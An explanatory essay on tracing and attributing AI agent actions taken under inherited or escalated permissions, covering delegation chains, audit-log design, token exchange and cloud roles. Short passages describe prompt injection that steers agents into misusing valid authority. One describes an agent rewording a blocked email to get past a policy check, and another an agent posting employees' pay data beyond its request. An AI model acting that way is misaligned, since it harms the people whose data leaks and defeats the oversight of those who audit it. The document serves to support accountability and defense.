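# Tracing and Attributing AI Agent Actions Taken with Inherited or Escalated Permissions

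## How agents come to act with someone else's permissions

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out over several steps by calling other programs. Many of those actions need permissions that belong to someone else. An agent that sorts a person's email reads the mailbox with that person's access. An agent that repairs a database may work for an hour in a role meant for human administrators. An agent may also do part of a job for another agent, which works for a person.

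Attribution means linking a recorded action to both its executor (the agent or component that carried it out) and its principal (the person, organisation or service whose authority it used). When a person types a command at a terminal, the two are usually the same, so one name in the log is enough. When an agent acts, they often differ, and a log that records only one name omits either the executor or the principal.

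### Agents, tools and credentials

To the services it uses, an agent is a client, a program that sends requests to a server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), starts from this point because it means that decades of practice in controlling access by ordinary programs also apply to agents. The language model produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with particular arguments, for instance to send an email or query a sales database. Many tools do little more than pass these requests to interfaces that the service already offered to other programs. The service receives a request and a credential, but has no access to the model or the conversation.

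A credential is whatever the caller presents to prove who it is or what it may do. Examples include passwords and API keys, which are long secret strings that programs use in place of passwords. A token is a credential that a login system issues after checking the caller, normally with an expiry time and a list of permitted operations. The common "bearer" token works for whoever holds it, so giving someone the token also gives them the authority it carries.

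A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "database administrator", that a system can grant to an account and later take away. A service account is an account used by a program rather than a person. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software security non-profit, groups machine accounts, service identities and agents' API keys as "non-human identities". It warns that these may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session.

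### Four routes to borrowed authority

The simplest way for an agent to act with a user's permissions is to use the token or open session created when the user logs in. South calls this impersonation and observes that services today often log an agent's calls exactly as they would log the user's own actions. Agents that click and type in a browser are the extreme case. They work inside the user's session and bypass the checks that a service applies to programs, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. The alternative is delegation, in which a principal grants authority to an agent and a credential identifies the two separately.

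An organisation can also create one service account, give it wide access and run several agents through it. The log then identifies the account, but not the agent that acted or the person it was serving. Attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share across agents or protect poorly, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An entry under a shared account may therefore come from any of its agents or from an attacker using a stolen key.

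An agent with modest permissions of its own can also take on a stronger role temporarily for one task, and should give it up afterwards. If the log records the role but not the account that took it on, investigators cannot tell from the log which holder of the role acted.

The last way an agent comes to act with someone else's permissions is through delegation by another agent. A planning agent divides a job and gives part of it to a sub-agent, which it may have created for the purpose, and the sub-agent can delegate some of that work in turn. The delegation chain is the ordered list of parties from the original principal to the executor. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the log records only part of this chain. Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The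 log records Agent B's call, but not that Agent A began the task or that Agent B picked the add-on while running.

An inherited permission is one that a user, a system or another agent has passed on to an agent. These routes can combine in any way. For example, an agent can inherit a task from one party and the access for it from another.

### Authorised elevation and unauthorised gain

An escalated permission is one beyond the agent's normal set. An agent can get one through authorised elevation, where someone entitled to grant extra access does so, ideally for a stated task and a limited time. It can also get one through unauthorised gain, where it ends up with access that nobody decided to give it.

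Agents can gain unauthorised permissions without a break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors list misconfiguration, overly broad entitlements and unintended inheritance of roles among the causes. They also describe systems that check permissions only at start-up and then rely on the stored result, which lets an attacker exploit an "allow" that is no longer valid. OWASP describes an implicit form of escalation, in which an agent picks up excessive permissions from a user's session or a service token.

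A case is harder to classify when an agent legitimately holds a permission but uses it for something the grant was never for. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Every access check passes, although the insider should not have been able to order the deletion.

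An agent can also follow instructions from someone other than its user. In a prompt injection attack, text that the agent reads as data, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the model then follows. Mishra and Sharad (2026) stress in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that the resulting actions still run under the authority that the user gave the agent. A log of permitted and refused requests will list them as permitted.

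### One export and three questions

A constructed case brings several of these routes together. Ana, a finance analyst, asks a planning agent for a quarterly report. The planning agent hands the retrieval of data to a sub-agent. The sub-agent takes on a temporary database-administrator role and exports 412 rows from the payroll table. The database writes one line:

`role=db_admin_temp  action=EXPORT  table=payroll  rows=412`

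Every field is correct. An investigator who starts from this line will probably go looking for a human administrator. To ask who did it is to ask three things at once:

- Who executed the action? The retrieval sub-agent did. The role cannot be the executor, because any account with the right to take it on would have produced the same line.
- Whose authority did the action use? The sub-agent had the job because Ana asked the planning agent, which asked the sub-agent. It could open the payroll table because of the role, and the role's permissions come from whoever runs the database. Ana may have no right to see payroll data. If so, an entry with her name as the sole source of authority would mislead as badly as the existing one.
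- What caused the action? Ana's request may have mentioned staff costs. The planning agent may have worded the subtask too broadly, or the sub-agent may have tried a narrower query, met an error and reached for a stronger role. A document in the finance folder may have carried an injected instruction. The line in the log is the same in each case.

The repair depends on the cause. If the role was too easy to take on, the database team has to narrow it. If an injected document caused the export, narrowing the role limits the damage but leaves the agent just as easy to manipulate.

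*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, separates who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool it used and under whose authority. The framework also requires the coordinating agent's record to contain the full details of each worker's action. A summary such as "the agent decided to export the table" would not show whether someone delegated the decision or the agent made it alone.

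Mishra and Sharad, by contrast, leave out most of the third question. Their method ties an action to the delegation under which it ran, without trying to infer whether the action reflects intent, error or manipulation. That limit is reasonable. A system can record the executor and the authority at the moment of the action, since both are facts about programs and credentials. But the cause depends partly on what would have happened otherwise (would the sub-agent have exported payroll without that document?), which can't be established from a log entry alone.

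### What logs, alerts and traces each provide

Logging means recording events. Monitoring means watching them as they happen and raising an alert when something looks wrong. Traceability means being able to follow an action back along its delegation chain. Accountability means being able to determine whether the action broke a rule and who is responsible. In Ana's case, logging worked. Monitoring may have worked too, since an alert on payroll exports could have gone off within seconds, but it would have shown only the role. Traceability failed, and accountability failed as a result.

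Nian and colleagues say that accountability requires auditability, which they define as the system producing, preserving and exposing enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the later work of reconstructing events from that evidence. In one of their examples, an agent queries customer records and tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the text, a human approves the second version, and the agent sends it. A log that records only the query and the sent email is accurate, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent followed the policy throughout or tried to get around it.

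Monitoring can miss the misuse of borrowed authority. In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on and uses it to gain the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Because the actions run under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

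*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can tie to a task a human authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that issues security guidance, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The figure is a rough indication at best, because it is self-reported and the paper itself qualifies it with "if representative".

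Audit logs and execution traces both matter for closing the gap. An audit log records who did what to which resource and when, and is kept for later investigation. An execution trace records which step of a computation triggered which other step, and developers mostly use it to find faults and delays. For Ana's report, a good trace could connect the planning agent's request to the sub-agent and the sub-agent's query to the export, which would identify the executor and part of the cause.

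The trace could still fail to show whose authority each step relied on. Mishra and Sharad point out that one delegation can cover steps with no causal link between them, such as parallel searches or a later retry, and that one connected run can pass through several delegations. If the retrieval sub-agent serves Ana and a colleague in the same hour, finding two steps in the same trace does not prove that they came from the same person's request.

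### The problem before agents

The problem long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code) wrote debugging output to a file of the user's choice and usage statistics to a file in its own system directory. To let it write the statistics, the operators had given it a licence to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

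Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence on its own file, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write to that file without using its own licence.

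Like the compiler, Ana's sub-agent gets its task from one source and its role from another. Security writers now call an agent a "confused deputy" when it has more privileges than its user and someone tricks it into misusing them. OWASP attributes the weakness partly to the agent's inability to tell authorised requests from injected instructions. The problem is harder to diagnose in agents because they choose their calls while they run. An engineer could list every place where the compiler's fixed code opened a file, but no such list exists in advance for an agent.

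Hardy's remedy concerns prevention, but Linux has long had a partial solution for recording who acted. An administrator often logs in under a personal account and then switches to root, the all-powerful account, so a log of the current account would show only root. Linux therefore keeps a second number for each process, the login identifier, for the account used to log in. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)*, the manual page for the module that sets this number, restricts the module to entry points such as the login program and the remote-access server. Programs that switch accounts, such as `sudo` and `su`, must not use it, because they would replace the original identifier with that of the new account.

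*Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) demonstrates the effect. When a user whose ID is 1000 switches to root, the current user ID becomes 0, but the login ID stays at 1000, even if the user opens another shell from there. With auditing on, each event from a privileged command also includes the login ID.

The arrangement depends on correct configuration. In two reported cases, logging continued but the audit field held the wrong user ID. In the mailing-list thread *auid field when switching user*, a user logged in with ID 1000, switched to root and found 0 in the field. One reply suggested that the module was missing from the login programs. The defect report *PAM misconfiguration for auditd results in audit trail loss* describes the opposite mistake, in which the module was in a shared configuration file, so it ran again when the user switched and overwrote the original user's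 ID.

Even when the login identifier works correctly, it is not enough to trace everything an agent does. A process passes the identifier to any process it starts on the same machine, but not to a database it queries over the network. The identifier also shows which login a command came from, not who or what ran it, so if Ana runs an agent in her own session, her commands and the agent's carry the same number.

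The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, published in May 2025, sorts threats to agents into twelve categories for red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In the last category, "Agent Untraceability", testers create scenarios in which agents act with "inherited or escalated permissions" and evaluate whether the system logs, monitors and attributes those actions accurately. The category covers roles that come from users, systems or other agents, and has testers trace actions back to a responsible user or system entity. It sets no pass mark for accuracy and does not list the fields a log entry would need for the tracing to succeed.

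## Theory: what a record must contain before an action can be attributed

Tracing an agent's actions back to a person requires knowing which fields a log entry needs. Two papers from 2026 address this question. Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary logs lack necessary information. Nian and colleagues begin with the verdict an auditor has to reach and work out what evidence it requires.

### Different delegations, identical logs

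In Mishra and Sharad's account, a delegation can last longer than any single run of the agent, and an agent may hold several delegations at once, from the same person or from different people. The problem is to match each logged action to the delegation that authorised it.

In the paper's smallest example, one agent holds two delegations, d1 and d2, for overlapping periods. The log records six actions in three office programs: Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for internal web pages. Each entry has a trace identifier, a label that tracing software attaches to every step of one connected computation.

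| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Read file r1 in Drive | A |
| e2 | Read messages r2 in Slack | B |
| e3 | Read file r3 in Drive | A |
| e4 | Read page r4 in Confluence | B |
| e5 | Post message r5 in Slack | B |
| e6 | Write file r6 in Drive | A |

The paper offers two rules for sorting these events, one in which d1 covers everything in trace A and one in which it covers everything in Drive. Both rules pick out e1, e3 and e6, so the example as printed fails to distinguish them.

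Suppose delegation d1 covers trace A and delegation d2 covers trace B. Then the Confluence page was read and the Slack message was posted under the same delegation. If d2 instead covers only the two Slack events and d1 covers the rest, the message was posted under a delegation that was never used to open the page. An investigator who suspects that the post leaked the page's contents needs to know which of these happened, but the log is the same for both.

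Another example in the paper is correct as printed. One agent takes five actions in a document program and Slack within a short time, and each action has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, by program two, and by trace five.

The general result applies to a log that records events, the causal links between them, and each event's attributes, such as actor, action, resource, outcome and time. If none of these attributes encodes the delegation, at least two different assignments of events to delegations produce exactly the same log. Mishra and Sharad call the assignment of actions to delegations non-identifiable, which in statistics means that even complete data fit more than one value of a quantity.

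The proof treats logging as a function F. Its input is everything true about a run, including the set of delegations D and the real assignment R, and its output is the log:

`F(events, links, attributes, D, R) = (events, links, attributes)`

R appears only on the left. Suppose a log has at least two events and there were two delegations, d1 and d2. There is more than one way to divide the events between them so that each gets at least one. F gives the same output for every such division, so no procedure that uses only the output can recover R. The six events above can be divided in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways, and the log is consistent with all of them.

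### Authority and causation as separate graphs

Mishra and Sharad separate two graphs to explain why the causal links in a trace don't narrow the choice. In the execution graph, the points are events, and an arrow runs from each event to the events it triggered. In the authority graph, the points are delegations, and an arrow runs from each delegation to any further delegation created from it. The relation R from the proof connects the two graphs by assigning events to delegations. Tracing software records only the execution graph.

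The two graphs can divide the same work differently, and the paper proposes two checks for this. The first counts the disconnected pieces of the execution graph that contain a delegation's events. If there is more than one, the trace is too small a unit for finding out what the delegation did. The second looks for a single connected piece that contains events from different delegations, in which case the trace is too large a unit. Both checks need a delegation identifier on each event, which ordinary traces lack.

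The paper gives three reasons why it is not enough to label every action with a session or task identifier, though this would be simpler. Sub-agents that run in separate environments start their own sessions, so one delegation ends up with several labels. Retries also start new sessions. And a flat label cannot show that one grant came from another, which an investigator needs to know to trace a sub-agent's work back to the original request.

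These objections apply to how software usually issues session identifiers. A system could instead issue one label when Ana grants the task, pass it to every retry and sub-agent, and store the parent's label whenever an agent makes a new grant. That label would avoid all three objections, but it would function as a delegation identifier even if the system called it a session identifier.

### Four requirements for the record

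Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if its records let someone recover every event that ran under a given delegation, including events under delegations derived from it, without guessing from timestamps. They derive four requirements:

- Every event carries a lasting delegation identifier.
- The record represents authority separately from causation, so that a delegation can span several traces and a trace can contain several delegations.
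- The record shows which delegation came from which, so that a query about Ana's request also returns what the sub-agents did.
- All tools describe actions and resources in a shared vocabulary. Otherwise an investigator has to translate "createLink" in one program and "addMember" in another before seeing that both gave someone access.

According to the paper, ordinary audit logs meet none of the first three requirements and part of the last. Traces can carry a delegation identifier as an extra field, but tracing standards do not define what that field means.

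Someone has to decide who may issue delegation identifiers, and nobody may reuse an old one for a new grant, because a query would then mix two people's work. The record also needs an explicit value for "unknown", because an investigator who finds an empty field cannot tell whether the action ran without a delegation or the logging failed.

The paper's minimal format is weaker than the paper's own requirements. It makes seven fields compulsory: time, event identifier, delegation identifier, the human who originated the authority, the agent, the tool and the type of action. The resource and the parent delegation are optional. In Ana's case, an entry with only the compulsory fields would name Ana, the retrieval sub-agent and the database, but omit the payroll table, the planning agent and the temporary administrator role. If the sub-agent had its own delegation, the entry would also lack the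 link to the planning agent's delegation.

Another problem is that the paper's format has only one parent field, although its definitions allow a delegation to have several parents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that delegations in multi-agent systems can merge as well as branch, for example when two agents each pass part of their authority to the same helper.

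An action can also depend on two authorities at once, as with Hardy's compiler and Ana's sub-agent, but the format assigns each event to only one delegation and one human. The record in *SARC* lists the whole chain of principals and agents, along with the authority in force at the time of the call. The framework calculates that authority by intersection, so an action may go ahead only if every party in the chain has the right to perform it. If Ana has no right to see payroll data, the export is blocked, whatever the sub-agent's role permits.

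Some actions need approval from several people outside the chain, such as a manager and a finance officer. For these, *SARC* requires everyone's authority by default. A designer who wants any one approval to be enough has to declare that in advance.

### What the proof says about systems that record delegations

The proof is short because it assumes that nothing in the log depends on the delegation, from which it follows almost immediately that the log cannot reveal the delegation.

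Ordinary log fields often depend on which delegation an action used. If Ana's grant covers finance files and her colleague's covers personnel files, an investigator can match most actions to a grant by file name alone. If only one delegation was active that day, no sorting is needed. The proposition rules out a method that always succeeds on logs without delegation information. The paper's simulations address how often a reasonable guess is wrong.

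The proposition assumes that the system does not record the delegation, so it does not apply to one that does. A complete *SARC* record, for example, captures the delegation, at least where the chain is enough to tell one grant from another.

Many logs fall in between. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends a record for every task that one agent passes to another. The record contains both agents, the task, the skill used, the permission scopes and the outcome, plus identifiers for the workflow, the current step and the step that called it. The guide describes the calling step's identifier as a way to follow delegation chains, but it stores a causal link. The guide also recommends logging the authorisation token, but its sample format has a field only for the scopes. If Ana and her colleague hold the same scopes, the scopes field will not distinguish them.

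If the system issues a new workflow identifier for each user request, that identifier works as a delegation identifier in simple cases. It stops working when one workflow combines two people's grants, or when one grant leads to several workflows.

Investigators also need to know whether the value in a log's delegation field is correct. If the agent fills it in, an honest agent working under d1 and a compromised agent working under d2 can write the same entry, so the investigator still can't tell which history occurred. Mishra and Sharad therefore make a gateway, a component between agents and tools that observes each call, responsible for the value. The gateway issues or checks the identifier, ties it to a logged-in principal, and treats anything the agent adds as an untrusted hint.

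This should stop an agent from using an invented identifier or another person's. It may not catch an agent that holds two valid delegations from Ana and attaches the wrong one, since both would pass the check. Catching that would probably require a separate credential or an isolated process for each delegation, so that the gateway can identify the delegation from the connection.

### The five parts of an audit verdict

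Nian and colleagues ask for evidence of more than the delegation. They define an auditor's verdict as having five parts: the action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the record was protected against changes. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so they define five dimensions of auditability, with two measures for each.

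| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive for those actions. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases. |
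| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record can reveal it. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with a full responsibility chain. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered. |
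| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Integrity strength: a level from 0 to 3. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record. |

The paired measures detect different faults. The database line for Ana's export has full action coverage because the export appears in the log. If reconstructing the export takes four fields (operation, table, number of rows and destination), the line has three of them, so its fidelity is 0.75. Phase coverage, unlike gap burden, does not depend on the length of the missing phase. A record with nine phases out of ten has a coverage of 0.9 whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand.

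If no approval phase appears in the log, phase coverage alone cannot show whether nobody approved the action or the system failed to record the approval, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase could resolve this ambiguity, much as an explicit "unknown" does for a missing delegation identifier.

A system counts as auditable when seven of the ten measures reach thresholds its operator sets. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how convenient an audit is. The paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds, so two operators could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

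### How one missing field can block a verdict

Nian and colleagues consider policies that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". The result of checking a policy against a record is complied, violated or undecidable. Under their proposition, the result is undecidable if the policy depends on a field that is missing from every step that could be relevant to the policy.

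Suppose Ana's company requires a person to approve every payroll export, but its log format has no field for approvals. Nobody can then tell from the log whether any export complied, however many entries it has. The paper describes this result as not deep. It is useful mainly because it moves the decision about what the log can show to the design stage, when someone chooses the fields.

The proposition is slightly too strong as stated. A single rule might require approval for payroll exports and also limit them to 100 rows. This rule depends on both the approval field and the row count, so if the approval field is missing, the proposition makes the result undecidable. But Ana's sub-agent exported 412 rows, which breaks the rule whether or not anyone approved the export. Splitting the rule in two avoids the problem, because only the approval requirement is then undecidable. The proposition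 holds if "required" means that no verdict is possible without the field.

A record that contains every required field may still not be enough to attribute an action. An approval in one entry and an export in another do not establish who authorized the export unless the record shows that the approval was for that export.

### Whether a complete chain has to be correct

For each action, Nian and colleagues take the true responsibility chain to run from the immediate executor back to the original principal. For the payroll export, the chain consists of the retrieval sub-agent, the planning agent and Ana. They then find the longest unbroken part of that chain, starting from the executor, that an auditor can recover from the record. An action counts as fully attributed if the auditor can recover the whole chain.

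Suppose a system performs four such actions, each with a true chain of three members, and the auditor recovers three, three, one and zero of them. Attribution completeness is 2/4, or 0.5. Average chain depth is 7/4, or 1.75.

The formula compares the length of the recovered part of the chain with the length of the real chain. It defines the recovered part as a piece of the real chain, so it cannot account for cases where the auditor recovers a wrong chain.

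The score for a wrong chain therefore depends on how the tester applies the measure. If a log names the sub-agent, the planning agent and, wrongly, Ana's colleague Ben, a tester who only counts names will find three out of three and call the action fully attributed. A tester who checks whether each name is correct will find two correct links and call the attribution incomplete, the same result as for a log that left the last name blank. But investigators know to keep looking when a name is blank, whereas they may accuse Ben if the log names him. A test of attribution should report correct, missing and false chains separately.

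A correct chain can still omit the delegation identifier, which Mishra and Sharad require. Ana might give the planning agent two tasks on the same day, a quarterly report and a check of overtime payments, and the agent might pass both to the same retrieval sub-agent. The chain would be the same for every action: sub-agent, planning agent, Ana. The record would score 1.0 for attribution completeness without showing which task led to the payroll export. A record therefore needs the delegation identifier to identify the grant, as well as the chain to identify the parties.

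### Four levels of log integrity

All of this evidence is worthless if someone can quietly edit it. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a four-step scale:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic check ties them together.
- Level 2: the log is hash-chained. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
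- Level 3: the system digitally signs entries or batches of entries, so an outsider can check them without trusting the system that produced them.

The numbered steps are only roughly in order. Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, unless a copy of the latest fingerprint is kept where they cannot change it. Signatures on separate entries prove that nobody changed those entries, but not that none are missing. A well-protected log combines signatures with a hash chain, as the runtime tool described in the paper does.

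Protection also has to start when the system writes the entry. The paper's appendix notes that signing an old log cannot show that it was intact before the signature. No level on the scale tests whether an entry was true when it was written. If the database signs an entry that names only the temporary role, investigators can't tell from it who was using that role.

### Whether all five dimensions are necessary

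Nian and colleagues distinguish five dimensions because each can fail while the others hold. A log may contain every action but no approvals, or every approval but no link from a sub-agent to its caller. They also consider adding a sixth, but they classify timeliness under policy checkability and treat privacy as a limit on how to collect evidence. They admit that they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

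The argument that all five dimensions are necessary is weaker than it looks, because their number follows from the paper's choice to divide the verdict into five parts. The dimensions also overlap. The paper's formal model stores the approval state, the caller chain and the phase label as context fields of each step. If the list of necessary fields included those three, record fidelity would already measure much of what lifecycle coverage and attribution measure separately. Policy checkability overlaps with the other dimensions too, because it depends on which actions, phases and fields the record contains.

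*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) divides the required record differently, into the initiating principal and that person's permissions at the start, the delegation chain, the data accesses, and a "synthesis chain" that shows which agent combined which results. An auditor uses the synthesis chain to check whether the requester was entitled to the combined result. Suppose one sub-agent may read salary bands and another may read a list of job titles by employee. Each access could be legitimate even though the combined report tells Ana what her colleagues earn. A list of individual actions and their callers might not reveal this, although Nian and colleagues extend attribution from chains to graphs for outcomes that several components produce together.

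The five dimensions make a good checklist for a full audit, but attribution alone needs fewer. To establish who carried out the payroll export and under whose authority, an investigator needs an unaltered record of the action and the delegation behind it. The context matters when it contains part of the delegation, such as the moment when the sub-agent took on the role. An investigator can attribute the export without determining whether it broke a policy.

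### Intent and manipulation

A record that meets all these requirements still does not show why the agent acted. Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with an agent whose user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database. Then it opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a widely read Slack channel. The agent took all four actions under the user's delegation, and the log should record that, even though the user probably wanted only the first two.

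The paper proposes a way to flag such cases. For each delegation, the system records the combinations of tool type, action type, resource type and sensitivity that have occurred so far. If this set grows in a worrying way, such as a first access to confidential data, and nobody has approved wider authority, the system marks the delegation for review but does not identify the cause.

Investigating manipulation requires a record of where the agent's information came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds a provenance graph, which traces content from its source (an instruction, a retrieved document, a tool's output) to the action it influenced. The authority graph shows that the sub-agent was allowed to export payroll data for Ana, while the provenance graph might show that it read a document from outside the company just before the export. The review argues that a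 system should check both graphs before allowing an action, because content from an outsider should not determine how an agent uses valid authority.

*SARC* describes a practical version of this. A gateway tags all outside content with its source, and a rule can block or escalate any high-stakes action that relies on content with an untrusted tag. The tags would give investigators a short list of suspect documents, but they would not prove that a document changed the agent's decision, since an agent can read a malicious instruction and ignore it.

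### Liability in long chains

Knowing the chain does not settle who should bear the loss, which becomes harder to decide as the chain grows. *SARC* uses the term "attribution dilution" for a log that records an executor for every action but leaves the connection to the original person too obscure to follow. The framework keeps the log as a tree to preserve this connection. It does not resolve an attack in which someone who can influence when an agent calls a sub-agent could deliberately lengthen the chain.

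*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes contracts that make each party liable to the one that gave it the task. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's mistake costs A money, A can claim against B even though C made the mistake, and B can then claim against C.

Evidence passes along the same links. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it, so A monitors how well B monitors C. The signature proves that B wrote the report but not that B checked C's work properly, so the paper suggests that a third party certify B's monitoring.

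They recognise that this can break down in a long chain, because nobody can expect a user to audit an agent many steps away. Their remedy is the "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, call for stricter firebreaks than drafting an email does.

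The first option gives the user someone to claim against without an investigation of every sub-agent. But an agent has no money of its own, so if it accepts liability, its operator or an insurer has to pay. The proposal partly addresses this by having the agent place a financial stake in escrow before it starts work.

When an agent stops to ask for permission, approval creates a new, explicit grant that is easy to log and date. The grant's value depends on whether the person who approves it understands the request. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thought. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", where a person with no real control over a system is there mainly to take the blame.

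Suppose the planning agent had stopped at a firebreak to ask Ana for approval before its sub-agent took on the administrator role. If Ana has no right to see payroll data, she cannot grant that right to the agent, and her approval would only make her look responsible for the export. The agent should have asked whoever controls the payroll table. To do that, it needs to know whose authority the next step will use, so the delegation record must be available before the action as well as after it.

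## Protocol analysis: how credentials carry or lose the delegation chain

A service can log only the parties it can identify, and it identifies them mainly from the credential sent with a request. Ana's request passes through the planning agent and the retrieval sub-agent before it reaches the payroll database. At each hop, a program obtains, exchanges or forwards a credential, and the credential's design determines which names appear in the database's log.

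### Impersonation tokens

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for letting a program use a service on someone's behalf without learning that person's password. The user logs in to an authorization server and approves the access, and the server gives the program a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, adds a way to trade one token for another, which a program needs when it must call another service to answer a request. It is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes most internet protocols.

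A program that wants a new token must send the server a subject token, which represents the person it is working for. It may also send an actor token, which represents the program itself. If it sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token has Ana as its subject and no field for an actor, and the database would log:

`user=ana  action=EXPORT  table=payroll  rows=412`

If Ana had run the export herself, the log line would be the same, which is how Jones and colleagues intend impersonation to work. The authorization server can keep its own record of which program requested the exchange, so an investigator might find the planning agent there. But nothing in the database's log would prompt the investigator to check. The standard also lets operators accept exchange requests without checking which program sent them, in which case the server may be unable to identify the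 program either.

Some tokens have a `client_id` field that identifies the registered program that requested them, and a service could log that too. The field is of limited help because one registration can cover every run of the planning agent for every employee. South considers a client identifier too uninformative to serve as an agent's identity.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. If those figures are roughly correct, most agents' actions are logged under the identity of someone or something else.

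### Delegation tokens and the actor field

If the program sends both tokens, the server can issue one that identifies both parties. After Ana gives the planning agent its task, the agent could obtain this token for its call to the retrieval sub-agent:

```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "aud": "https://retrieval.example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` field holds the subject, `aud` holds the service that the token is for, and `act` holds the actor. The retrieval sub-agent then exchanges this token for one that the payroll database will accept. The server puts the new actor on the outside and moves the earlier one inward:

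```
{
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "aud": "https://payroll.example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "retrieval-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

From this token the database could write:

`user=ana  actor=retrieval-agent  via=planning-agent  action=EXPORT  table=payroll  rows=412`

That line contains the whole delegation chain. It exists only if someone has configured the database to copy the nested field into its log, because the standard defines the token but not how services log it.

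A service that follows the standard may base its access decision on the subject and the current actor, but must ignore earlier actors, whose names are "informational only". Suppose the security team learns that an attacker controls the planning agent, and a request then reaches the database with the retrieval sub-agent as current actor and the planning agent nested inside as an earlier actor. The database can log the planning agent's name but can't refuse the request because of it. The authorization server has to refuse instead, by declining to issue the token.

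The `act` field holds only identities. It has no place for the time of each handover or the permissions each agent held, so a chain of three names doesn't show whether the planning agent passed on all of its permissions. The field also lacks a delegation identifier, so two separate tasks from Ana would produce the same chain. An agent can also appear in the chain twice if it exchanges its own token a second time, perhaps to use it with a different service.

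A related field, `may_act`, names in advance who is allowed to become the actor. Ana's token could list the planning agent there, and the authorization server could then reject an exchange by any other program. This works for an agent that exists when Ana logs in, but it is less useful for a sub-agent that the planning agent creates ten minutes later.

The second exchange is the weakest point because the server decides whether to include an actor in the token it issues, and the standard has no detailed rules for handling an existing `act` field. Suppose the retrieval sub-agent presents the planning agent's token but not its own. One server might drop the field, and the log would show only Ana. Another might copy it unchanged, and the log would attribute the sub-agent's export to the planning agent. Both tokens would be valid, and neither server would report an error.

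### Cloud roles and the source identity

A temporary administrator role let Ana's sub-agent open the payroll table, so the database may never have received a token with her name in it. Cloud providers faced this problem earlier with human staff. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a user or program takes on a role by calling AssumeRole, which returns temporary credentials for a session with the role's permissions. For each action in the session, the CloudTrail audit log records the role and up to two clues about who is using it.

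One clue is the session name, a label that the caller supplies when it assumes the role. AWS's *Now easily identify the identity responsible for the actions performed using IAM* (2020) introduced a policy condition that lets an administrator specify what that name must be. The other is the source identity, which AWS (2021) added so that investigators could find the person behind a role without piecing together several log entries, possibly from several accounts.

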